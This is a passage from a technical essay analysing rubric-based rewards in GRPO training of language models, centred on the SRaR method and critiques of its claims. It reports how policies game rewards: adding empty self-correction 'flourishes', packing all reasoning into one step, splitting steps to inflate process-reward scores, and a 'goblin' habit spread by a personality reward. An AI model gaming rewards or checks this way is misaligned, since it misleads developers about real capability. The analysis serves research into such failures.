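A right answer without the flourish gets a negative advantage only when the average rubric credit exceeds the share of wrong answers. In the first example, the average credit was 0.2 and the share was 0.5, so A's advantage was positive. Suppose instead that B and C are right, D is wrong, and all three have the flourish. The totals are 1, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.4. The average credit is 0.3 and the share of wrong answers is 0.25, which gives A an advantage of −0.12. The update makes A less likely, even though it is right, because other right answers had the flourish.

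In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) study models that write mathematical proofs, which the program Lean checks. They prove that if the right responses in a group have a lower average total reward than the group as a whole, at least one right response has a negative advantage. They assume that the group contains both right and wrong responses, that the totals are not all equal, and that every reward has a positive weight. The right responses have a lower average total only if the wrong responses' average auxiliary credit exceeds theirs by more than the reward for a right answer. For example, if a right answer earns 0.5, two right responses have auxiliary credit of 0.1 and two wrong ones have 0.8, the totals are 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and both right responses have an advantage of −1.

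The case with A shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Yan and colleagues describe it as both. A falls below the group's mean of 1.05 even though the right answers average 1.27. Right answers can therefore get negative advantages in many groups that the proposition does not cover. The paper also assumes that auxiliary credit is independent of correctness. Right and wrong responses would then earn the same auxiliary credit on average, so the condition could be met only by chance.

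Other auxiliary rewards have the same effect. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a length penalty and six answers, three of them right. The penalty lowers the rewards of the right answers from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest right answer falls from 1 to about −0.2.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, derives a threshold for one such reward. A right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer earned 0. If half of the right answers earn each amount, the longer ones have a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the group's answers are right, which means 11 or more in a group of 16. Training therefore discourages longer correct solutions on the problems where the policy does best.

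The scores in *Think Twice* are consistent with this. In a run on mathematics and science, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps. By step 78, more groups had passed the threshold and accuracy had dropped to 34.3%. The solutions were already short at step 40, with a median of 1,122 tokens, so shortness alone does not explain the decline. The developer later changed the algorithm to prevent right answers from having negative advantages but did not repeat this run, so the explanation remains untested.

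Yan and colleagues compared training on correctness alone with training on a mixed reward that also included length and repetition. All three had the same range and weight, so length and repetition together could outweigh correctness. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Before training | Correctness alone | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F-test, share solved | 84.6% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
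| MathOlympiadBench, problems solved | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| PutnamBench, problems solved | 25 | 27 | 24 |

With the mixed reward, the model wrote shorter proofs but solved slightly fewer problems than before training. The differences are small, and the comparison can't separate the effect of negative advantages from the general pressure to write less.

### How a small edge becomes a habit

One update changes the policy very little, so the effect depends on whether successive updates push in the same direction. In the first example, the main reward alone pushes the flourish up by 1 in response B and down by 1 in response D, for a net push of zero. The mixed reward pushes it up by 1.30 and down by only 0.56, for a net push of 0.74. If the flourish is equally common in right and wrong answers, the main reward's pushes cancel over many groups, while the rubric's pushes add up.

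Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the flourish by 1.02. If the flourish begins in 5% of responses, it reaches 28% after 100 updates, 73% after 200 and 95% after 300. Real training is less regular, because a group can reinforce the flourish only if some of its responses have it and others do not. With groups of eight, 34% of groups are mixed in this way when 5% of responses have the flourish, and 99% are when half of responses have it. A gamed item can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then spread within a few dozen steps, as some of the planted features in CHERRL did.

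OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew out of a small, unintended preference in a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same task. The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, where the reward did not apply.

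The personality reward was not a rubric item. Repeated updates are also only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had trained later models to imitate model-written responses, many of which contained the creatures.

In an example with rubrics, Xie and colleagues counted self-correction phrases in 960 solutions to AIME 2025 competition problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.9 per solution before training and 25.4 after training in which the rubric verdicts were merged into a single score. This fits a policy that has learned to display checking for credit. But they give no count for a policy trained without a rubric, and reinforcement learning on mathematics may increase self-correction by itself. The share of solutions they classed as stuck in a loop fell from 56.8% to 48.1%. Their definition of a loop also covers repeated headings and duplicate paragraphs, so the untrained model must have looped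 mostly in ways other than self-correction.

### When every response meets the item

The rubric item stops affecting the update once every response has the flourish. If all four responses in the first example have it, the totals are 1.4, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean rises by 0.4 along with every total, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as without a rubric. The average reward on the developers' charts still stays 0.4 higher.

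A bonus that multiplies rewards can vanish in the same way. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a bonus that raises the reward of every right answer in a group by the same factor. This also raises the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the bonus.

At any one time, many rubric items have the same verdict for every response in a group. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 cases of an item applied to a group of responses, from a medical training run with Qwen3-4B. Every response met the item in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%, so about three fifths of the verdicts had no influence on which responses the update favoured. Giving such an item a larger weight does not help, because it still adds the same amount to every response's score. *RARE* (2026) tracked a rubric's original items and found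 that the number on which all eight responses in a group received full credit grew during training, and grew faster later on.

Sometimes the whole rubric stops distinguishing between responses. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately to answer prompts and to write rubrics, and tested it on 100 prompts every 200 steps. Up to step 800, every response received the same reward in 27% to 32% of the groups. At step 1,000, this happened in 44% of them.

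Responses that receive identical verdicts can still differ in quality. *RuACT* took items that every response had met and had a second judge grade the responses on a continuous scale. The grades differed in 71% of cases, so the item had stopped producing a signal while the responses could still improve.

The item also keeps the habit in place. It has no effect while every response meets it, but it penalises the first response that doesn't, even if that response is right and has only left out an empty check. If A alone drops the flourish, the totals are 1, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and A's advantage is 0.47 instead of 1. If all four answers are right and A is still the only one without the flourish, the totals are 1, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.4, and A's advantage is −1.73.

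## Separate advantages for the answer and the rubric

In the examples so far, the training code added the rubric credit to the main reward and then compared the sums. Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), a method from Xie and colleagues, instead computes one advantage from the final answer and another from the rubric, then adds them. They posted the paper in May 2026 and revised it in November.

Xie and colleagues object to mixed rewards because credit for some responses changes the advantage of another. In the previous section, this effect lowered the plain right answer's advantage from 1 to 0.56. They therefore want the baseline for the answer to depend only on the answer.

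SRaR also gives each step of a response its own rubric score. In 1,000 sampled problems, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a right answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were right. An advantage that is the same for every token reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those right ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes this step-level credit as the SRaR paper's contribution and doesn't mention the separate advantages. The full method makes both changes, so its headline results don't show how much either one helps.

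### The algorithm

The policy must divide its solution into numbered steps, each under its own heading, and put the final answer in a box. For every rubric item, the judge returns a verdict and the number of the step the item concerns. The judge can also report that an item spans the whole solution or has no relevant step.

Suggested steps have a total budget of 0.8, pitfalls −1.0 and bonuses 1.0, and items of the same type split their budget equally. In the algebra rubric from the first section, each of the three suggested steps is worth about 0.27. The only pitfall subtracts 1.0 and the only bonus adds 1.0, so the bonus is worth more than all the suggested steps together. The answer item has no budget. The rubric credit for a whole response lies between −1.0 and 1.8.

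The training code then does the following:

1. It adds a response's accuracy score and a format reward with a weight of 0.1. The sum is *r*.
2. It computes the ordinary GRPO advantage from the group's values of *r*.
3. For each step number *k*, it adds up the credit for the items that the judge tied to that step. The sum is *d*.
4. It subtracts the mean of *d* for that step number and divides by the standard deviation. Only responses with at least one item tied to that step count.
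5. It adds the result to the advantage of every token in the step.

A token in step *k* of response *i* therefore has the advantage

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{i,k} - \text{mean}(d_k)}{\text{std}(d_k)}$$

The first mean includes only accuracy and format rewards, and the second includes only rubric credit. Tokens in a step with no rubric items get only the first term.

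Suppose the policy writes four two-step responses to the algebra problem. E multiplies the equations and gets 10. F also gets 10, but by solving for *x* and *y*. G multiplies the equations, drops the 2 and answers 12. H makes an arithmetic error while solving for *x*. In each response, the judge ties the third suggested step to Step 2 and everything else to Step 1.

| Response | Main reward | Credit in Step 1 | Credit in Step 2 | Advantage in Step 1 | Advantage in Step 2 |
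|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: right, by the product | 1 | 1.53 | 0.27 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| F: right, by solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| G: wrong, loses the 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.58 |
| H: wrong, slip in solving | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 | −1.58 |

All four responses follow the format, so the format reward doesn't affect their advantages. E and F have an answer advantage of 1, and G and H have −1, whatever the judge decides. The rest of each advantage comes from the rubric. F's answer is correct, but its advantage in Step 1 is only 0.29 because E's credit raised the mean for that step and F's method earned no credit. G loses 1.0 for falling into the pitfall but gains 1.0 from the bonus the judge gives for using the approach.

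The comparison matches steps by number, regardless of their content. If one response expands the product in Step 1 and another in Step 2, the same work enters two different means. Only the ratios between the three budgets matter, because multiplying all three by ten would also multiply the standard deviation by ten, which cancels the change.

With no rubric items, the formula reduces to ordinary GRPO. Xie and colleagues also prove that the update splits exactly into a GRPO update for the answer and a second update for the rubric, and they state a proposition that the full update is unbiased.

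### Results

Xie and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on 16,560 mathematics problems with an average of 7.5 rubric items each. They switched off the models' extended reasoning mode and trained for 200 steps with groups of eight responses, using the settings of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. They mainly compared their method with that of Gunjal and colleagues, which gives each response one rubric score.

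The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| DAPO, no rubric | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| One rubric score per response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| SRaR | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Most of the improvement came from training without a rubric. Compared with that training, a single rubric score added 1.70 points at 8B and 0.75 at 32B, while SRaR added 5.27 and 3.50. SRaR therefore beat the single rubric score by 3.57 points at 8B and 2.75 at 32B.

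At 8B, the lead was largest on AIME 2025 (5.83 points) and OlympiadBench (5.64), and there was none on Minerva. Xie and colleagues attribute this pattern to solution length, because the lead correlated strongly with the average number of steps (0.91 over the six benchmarks). The larger model's results don't fit this explanation well. Its lead was below 1 point on four benchmarks and came almost entirely from OlympiadBench (7.42) and Minerva (6.62), where solutions averaged only 1.6 steps.

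There is better evidence that SRaR helps on hard problems. Xie and colleagues divided OlympiadBench into fifths by how much the untrained model wrote for each problem. SRaR's lead grew from 0.7 points in the fifth with the shortest responses to 13.4 in the fifth with the longest. In that last fifth, the SRaR policy also wrote less, averaging 3,645 tokens against 5,933.

SRaR also had the best results on three of four code-generation benchmarks. But the tests that remove parts of the method cover only mathematics with the 8B model, so they don't show which parts produced the gains in code.

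The credit depends on the judge's verdict and the step it names. In the hand-marked sample from the first section, the judge and the two human markers agreed on 89.3% of verdicts, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, which corrects for chance agreement. Where both sides named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge matched the human markers on both verdict and step for only about 72% of items. Replacing GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the judge lowered SRaR's average by 1.67 points to 70.86, still above the single rubric score.

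In the same sample of 100 responses, correct solutions met 74.2% of the suggested steps and incorrect ones met 24.7%. Correct solutions fell into 2.5% of the pitfalls and incorrect ones into 24.2%. The rubric therefore mostly favoured the same solutions as the main reward. This is reassuring about the judge, but it makes these rubrics a weak test of any defence against gaming.

Xie and colleagues also report that SRaR improved the reasoning itself. They had each policy solve the AIME 2025 problems once and had a separate judge check each step. The share of solutions with a right answer and no faulty step was 46.7% (14 solutions) for SRaR and 34.5% (10 solutions) for the single rubric score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks and found that the standard deviation of accuracy across random seeds was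 5 to 15 percentage points. A 12-point gap after one pass over 30 problems is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

The step judge could also see the correct final answer. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that a reference answer biases such judgments. Its verifier tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and to reject sound steps when it was wrong. The same bias would help to produce SRaR's result that none of its 14 correct solutions contained a faulty step.

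### What separation adds

One ablation, a test that removes a single part of the method, combines correctness and rubric satisfaction into one reward and assigns it to the tokens of the steps that received rubric scores. This variant averaged 72.06, only 0.47 points below the full method.

The merged variant is 3.10 points ahead of the single rubric score, so it keeps about seven eighths of SRaR's 3.57-point lead without separate advantages. The remaining eighth may not come entirely from separation, because the full method also applies the answer's advantage to every token, while the merged variant assigns no advantage to steps without a rubric score.

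| Benchmark | Separate advantages | Merged reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.15 | 62.60 | −1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.06 | 46.67 | +2.39 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.73 | 93.28 | −0.55 |
| MATH500 | 94.4 | 94.6 | −0.2 |
| Minerva | 64.71 | 64.71 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.15 | 70.47 | +2.68 |
| Average | 72.53 | 72.06 | +0.47 |

The merged variant is better on three benchmarks, worse on two and tied on one. Xie and colleagues say that separation helps most on harder benchmarks, citing AIME 2025. But the merged variant is ahead on AIME 2024, the previous year's edition of the same competition.

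The difference on OlympiadBench is 18 of its 674 problems, each attempted once. If the two variants had tied on that benchmark, the average gap would have been 0.03 points. Each AIME score is an average over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a standard error of 1.2 points for an AIME 2024 score measured this way. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither AIME difference is clearly more than chance.

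Training also adds noise, because a different random seed produces a different policy. Xie and colleagues report no repeated training runs. As a rough guide to the size of this noise, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can improve small language models, repeated its training runs with three seeds. Most of the standard deviations were between one and three points, and the largest in mathematics was 5.6. Those runs used another model and other training methods, and an average over six benchmarks should vary less than a single score. Even so, a difference of 0.47 points is well within the range that a new seed could plausibly produce.

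Xie and colleagues treat a larger gap, of 0.59 points, as negligible. DAPO scored 67.26 in the main comparison and 67.85 when they trained it without the step format, and they call these results "virtually identical".

### Why the policy put everything into one step

Removing the rubric's own normalisation lowered average accuracy by 15.77 points to 56.76, more than thirty times the loss from merging the rewards. The untrained model scored 53.02 with the same step format, so this change eliminated about four fifths of the improvement from training. The resulting policy did worse than the untrained model on Minerva (49.26 against 55.51) but was still well ahead on AIME 2024 (45.10 against 26.77).

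This variant computed the answer's advantage separately, keeping rubric scores out of the mean and standard deviation for accuracy and format, but it was by far the worst version of SRaR. It had no baseline for the rubric. The code added the raw credit *d* to each token's advantage, so a response gained from meeting an item even if every other response had met it too.

The policy learned to put all its reasoning under the heading "Step 1". The formula rewards this because it gives every token in a step that step's full credit, rather than dividing the credit among the tokens. For example, if four responses have the right answer and meet all three suggested steps in the algebra rubric, the answer's advantage is zero for all of them. Ignoring the bonus, a response that spreads the work over three steps gets 0.27 on each token, because each step earns the credit for one item. A response that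 does the same work in one step gets 0.8 on each token, because that step earns the credit for all three items.

Both numbers are positive, so both kinds of response become more likely, but the packed one is reinforced three times as strongly. Even after every response has packed its work into one step, the rubric keeps reinforcing whatever the policy writes, including mistakes and repetition, and a longer step has more tokens with the same positive advantage. When all the answers to a problem are wrong, the main reward gives no signal, and any positive rubric credit makes those wrong answers more likely.

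Xie and colleagues show one response from this policy. In the problem, a player repeatedly replaces numbers on a desk with the remainder when their sum is divided by 11. The response reaches the right answer, but in a single step of more than 4,000 tokens, with repeated self-verification, alternative approaches and restatements.

They explain that normalisation prevents the collapse by removing credit for items that every response satisfies. That is true only if the responses also satisfy those items in the same steps. The table shows how each design handles packing in the earlier group of four right answers.

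| Rubric's contribution to the advantage | Work spread over three steps | All work in Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw credit | 0.27 on every token | 0.80 on every token |
| Normalised, one response of four packed | −0.58 in Step 1, 0 elsewhere | 1.73 on every token |
| Normalised, all four packed | – | 0 |

Every response in the second row meets the same items, but the packed one has 0.8 in Step 1 while the others have 0.27. Normalising by step number turns this difference into a large advantage for packing. This advantage disappears only when every response in the group is packed.

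The policy trained with the full method nevertheless kept writing solutions in several steps, and the formula alone doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that normalised credit averages zero across the responses that share a step number, so it can't make everything the policy writes more likely, the way raw credit did. Real responses also differ in which items they meet, which may have hidden the gain from packing. A developer who adopts SRaR should still track the number of steps during training.

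Other kinds of step-level reward have led to similar behaviour. Rahman and colleagues trained policies with rewards from a process reward model, which judges whether each step is correct. The policies gamed these rewards by splitting the work into extra steps or shrinking it to a single one. One of the rewards included the share of steps that the model marked as correct. If three of four steps are right, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises it to 90% without fixing the wrong one.

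In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also saw a policy collapse into one very long step. They attributed the collapse to a per-step baseline and replaced it with a per-token one, so a per-step baseline does not reliably prevent this problem. The policy decides where each step begins and ends, so it can exploit any reward whose total depends on those boundaries.

### The fall in looping

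The looping figures are the most direct evidence that SRaR reduced a gamed behaviour. Xie and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and counted a solution as looping if it met any of these conditions:

- It contained more than 20 self-correction phrases.
- The heading for Step 1 appeared more than once.
- It repeated other step headings.
- More than 10% of its paragraphs were duplicates.

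| Policy | Looping solutions | Self-correction phrases per solution | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| One rubric score per response | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| SRaR | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

SRaR nearly halved the looping rate relative to the single rubric score. Two of the four conditions concern step headings, which scoring by step number might affect directly, but the number of self-correction phrases also fell by about 40%. It was still about 16 times as high as before training.

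In one case, the policy with a single rubric score wrote 30,922 characters on a problem about a rectangle inscribed in a circle, with 34 revision phrases, and reached the length limit before giving an answer. The SRaR policy solved the same problem in four steps and 6,640 characters.

The two trained policies were about equally accurate when they did not loop. SRaR's higher accuracy on this benchmark came from looping less often and from getting more of its looping solutions right. This doesn't prove that loops cause wrong answers, because a policy may loop mainly on problems it can't solve anyway. The sizes of these differences are also approximate, because the looping figures for the policy with a single rubric score imply an overall accuracy of 39.4%, while its accuracy on the same benchmark in the main results is 43.2%.

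The paper attributes the fall in looping to the separate advantage estimator in one place and to the step-level rewards in its analysis of looping. There it argues that a policy can commit to a finished step once that step has earned its own reward. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations, because SRaR differs from the single rubric score in both its advantage estimator and its rewards.

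The merged variant could have helped to show whether step-level credit or separate advantages reduced looping, since it assigns credit by step but does not separate the advantages. A looping rate of around 26% would have pointed to step-level credit, and a rate of around 48% to separation. Xie and colleagues trained this variant but report only its accuracy. They also give no looping rate for DAPO, so it is unknown how much of the looping under the single rubric score came from the rubric.

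## Whether separation removes the incentive

Xie and colleagues make a stronger claim for separate advantages than better benchmark scores. With the rubric credit outside the answer's baseline, they write, "no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric". The argument behind this runs as follows:

1. With a mixed reward, the training code computes the baseline from the total rewards.
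2. A response that games an item rises above this baseline. It also raises the baseline, which pushes honest responses down.
3. If the rubric credit stays out of the baseline, neither of these things happens.
4. Gaming therefore no longer pays.

The statement about totals is true by definition, but the gain from gaming comes from the credit itself, not from the baseline. Suppose none of four responses has the flourish, and then response B adds one and earns 0.4. B's total rises by 0.4 and the group's mean rises by 0.1, so B's lead over the mean grows by 0.3. If the baseline excluded the credit, B's lead would grow by the full 0.4. Including the credit in the baseline therefore reduces B's gain by a quarter.

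The other three responses each lose 0.1, which is the effect Xie and colleagues object to. But B's advantage is also lower by 0.1, and an equal shift for every response doesn't change the average update.

### What a baseline can and cannot change

The proof goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the family of learning rules that GRPO belongs to. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy produces response *y*, and ∇ log π(*y*) for the direction in which the parameters have to move to make *y* more likely. The update multiplies this direction by the reward minus a baseline *b*. If *b* does not depend on which response the policy happened to write, its average contribution is

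$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = b \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

Subtracting the average credit does not change the average push towards the flourish, as a small example shows. Suppose a single parameter controls whether the policy writes the flourish, and it currently does so 20% of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 for writing the flourish and −0.2 for leaving it out, and each response moves the parameter by its gradient times its advantage. If the flourish receives a credit of 0.4 and there is no baseline, the average push is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.064. Subtracting the average credit of 0.08 gives the flourish an advantage of 0.32 and its absence an advantage of −0.08. The average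 push is then 0.2 × 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.08 × 0.2, which is again 0.064. The second term comes from discouraging plain responses.

Williams allows a different baseline for each network parameter, so the theorem covers designs with several baselines. He notes that his analysis gives no basis for preferring one baseline to another, although the choice does affect how noisy the updates are.

GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, which, as noted earlier, only makes the steps a little shorter. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact factor. In a group of *G* responses, the total reward is the response's own reward plus *G* − 1 times the average *b* of the others, so

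$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

With groups of eight, the update is one-eighth smaller. The contributions from the main reward and the rubric shrink by the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't change.

### One mean or two

Write *r* for the main reward and *u* for the rubric credit. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

$$(r_i + u_i) - \overline{(r + u)} = (r_i - \bar r) + (u_i - \bar u)$$

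The left side is a mixed reward minus its baseline. On the right, each reward has its own baseline. If the algorithm subtracts means and does nothing else, the two designs give every response the same advantage. Here are the four responses from the earlier example, where a right answer earns 1 and the flourish 0.4:

| Response | Total minus its mean | Answer minus its mean | Rubric minus its mean | Sum of the two parts |
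|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, plain | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| B: right, flourish | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C: wrong, plain | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| D: wrong, flourish | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The rubric doesn't affect A's answer term, which stays at 0.5, but A loses 0.2 in the rubric term, the same amount it lost when the credit was in the common baseline. The two losses are equal for any group, any number of rewards and any judge, whether or not the judge is fooled, so keeping the rubric out of the answer's baseline can't, by itself, change what the policy learns.

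The identity also helps to interpret an experiment by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *GDPO*. Their method normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. They trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the format, and ran each method five times. GDPO did better on both rewards than ordinary GRPO on the sum. They also tried subtracting the mean from the summed reward without dividing by the standard deviation. This version matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. By the identity, it is the same algorithm as separate baselines without division, so GDPO added only a change of scale.

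Any real difference between separate and mixed rewards must come from the standard deviations, from a rule about which responses can earn rubric credit, or from assigning that credit to particular steps.

### What the standard deviations do

With a mixed reward, the algorithm divides both parts by the same number, so a flourish worth 0.4 of a right answer stays worth 0.4 of a right answer. With separate advantages, it divides each part by that part's own standard deviation. In the example these are 0.5 for the answer and 0.2 for the rubric. If both terms have equal weight, the advantages are:

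| Response | Answer's advantage | Rubric's advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, plain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B: right, flourish | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C: wrong, plain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| D: wrong, flourish | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With separation, the plain right response (A) ties with the wrong response that has the flourish (D), and the update neither reinforces nor discourages either one. Under the mixed reward, A was clearly ahead of D. B's lead over A has grown from 0.74 to 2. The rubric used to have two fifths as much influence as the answer, and separation has made their influence equal.

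The size of the credit no longer matters, either. If the flourish earned 0.01 instead of 0.4, the standard deviation of the rubric credit would shrink in proportion and the table would be the same. With a mixed reward, the size cancels out only in tied groups. With separate normalisation and equal weights, it cancels out in every group where some responses have the flourish and others don't.

A rare flourish earns an even larger advantage. If a group of eight has four right answers and only one response, a wrong one, has the flourish, that response gets a rubric advantage of 2.65 and a total of 1.65, while each right answer gets a total of 0.62. The update then reinforces the wrong response more than twice as strongly as any right one. With a mixed reward and a credit of 0.4 for the flourish, the wrong response would have had an advantage of −0.32 and each right one 0.96.

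Williams's theorem covers subtracting a baseline but not dividing by a standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the divisor depends on the sampled responses and on the current policy, so the average GRPO update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. For a single right-or-wrong reward, the difference is fairly harmless. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises a quantity that always rises with the probability *p* of a correct answer. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives this quantity as 2 arcsin √*p* for large groups. The division changes how much each prompt counts, but the best policy is still one that is always right.

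The same calculation works for a yes-or-no rubric item. Let *f* be the probability that the policy writes the flourish. With large groups and equal weights, and leaving aside the limits that GRPO puts on each step, separate advantages push the policy towards higher values of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p} + 2\arcsin\sqrt{f}$$

The objective is largest when the policy is always right and always writes the flourish, so it still rewards adding flourishes when every answer is already right. This incentive is strongest early in training. When half the answers are right and 5% have the flourish, one more percentage point of flourishes raises the objective 2.3 times as much as one more percentage point of right answers.

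*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to caption images, still gives a good reason to separate rewards. It proves that, with the other responses held fixed, a mixed-reward advantage depends only on the sum of a response's scores. An accurate but incomplete caption can therefore get the same advantage as a complete but inaccurate one. Normalising the rewards separately distinguishes such cases, which is useful when all the rewards measure something worth having. But it doesn't identify which of two kinds of credit is genuine, and in the four-response example it made the wrong kind count for more.

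### Rules about who earns credit, and where

Some methods combine separation with a gate. *PAPO* (2026) computes the rubric advantage only among correct responses, so D, whose answer is wrong, would get nothing for its flourish. B's answer is right, and B would still do better than A.

SRaR has no gate, but it assigns credit by step, and its design can sometimes remove the gain from a gamed item. When comparing responses on a step, it leaves out those with no items tied to that step. Suppose B and D write the flourish as an additional Step 3, while A and C stop after Step 2 and have no items tied to a third step. B and D are then compared only with each other, and because they have the same credit for Step 3, neither gains anything from the flourish.

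If they put the flourish at the end of Step 2 instead, the comparison includes A and C, and the flourish earns reward again. A policy could learn this. Still, looping may have fallen in Xie and colleagues' experiments partly because of a rule that gives no reward for tacked-on checking steps. That rule would work just as well if the answer and the rubric shared a baseline.

### The rubric's own baseline, or none

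"Keeping the rubric out of the baseline" can describe two different algorithms. In one, the rubric credit has its own baseline, as in the full version of SRaR. In the other, the code adds the raw rubric credit, with no baseline subtracted, to the answer's advantage.

Suppose all four responses have the flourish and all four answers are wrong. The answer's advantage is then zero for every response. If the rubric has its own baseline, its term is zero too, and the group has no effect. Without one, every response has an advantage of 0.4, and the update makes four wrong answers more likely. By Williams's theorem, a constant 0.4 would still cancel out on average over everything the policy could produce, but a single update uses only the responses that were sampled, and it reinforces them. The next update then starts from a policy that is more likely to produce similar responses.

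Xie and colleagues trained such a version, the one that collapsed into a single long step. It is a counterexample to their argument because it met the condition that was supposed to make gaming pointless, yet the policy still learned to earn rubric credit by rearranging its text. The full version, which differs only in normalising the rubric credit, did not collapse.

### The paper's own proposition

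Proposition Q.5, in the appendix to the SRaR paper, is hard to reconcile with the claim about incentives. It defines a response's reward at each token as the answer reward plus the rubric reward, and states that the SRaR update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected SRaR reward for any baseline independent of that token.

An unbiased estimate points, on average, in the direction that raises this expected reward, which includes the rubric reward. If the judge rewards empty checks, a policy that writes more of them has a higher expected reward, and the updates will on average push towards that policy. The proposition guarantees that the algorithm faithfully optimises the rubric reward. To show that gaming is not rewarded, the paper would have needed an objective without the rubric in it, and a proof that the rubric term averages to zero for gamed credit.

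The proof also doesn't fully cover the algorithm. It lists the standard deviations as components of the baseline, but the theorem is about subtracting a baseline, and the algorithm divides by the standard deviations. Xie and colleagues acknowledge one departure from the theorem, which is that including a response in its own group's statistics introduces a bias inversely proportional to the group size. For the means, Bay and Yearick's formula shows that this bias amounts to a harmless constant factor. But dividing by the standard deviations changes the objective even in very large groups, as the arcsine shows.

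### When an added reward is harmless

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a condition under which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The condition applies to reward shaping, in which developers add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the problem with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 100. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so riding forward and back gains 1 each time. The bicycle can repeat this without limit, so the best policy never reaches the goal. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles with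 a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The solution is to give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in it. Moving from *s* to *s*′ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards, or 1 if there is none. If the potential rises by 3 with each stretch of road, a move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3. A loop gains nothing from the shaping, and the bicycle is left with the cost of its moves. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further knowledge of the task.

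For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an episode is one response. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of *N* steps. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

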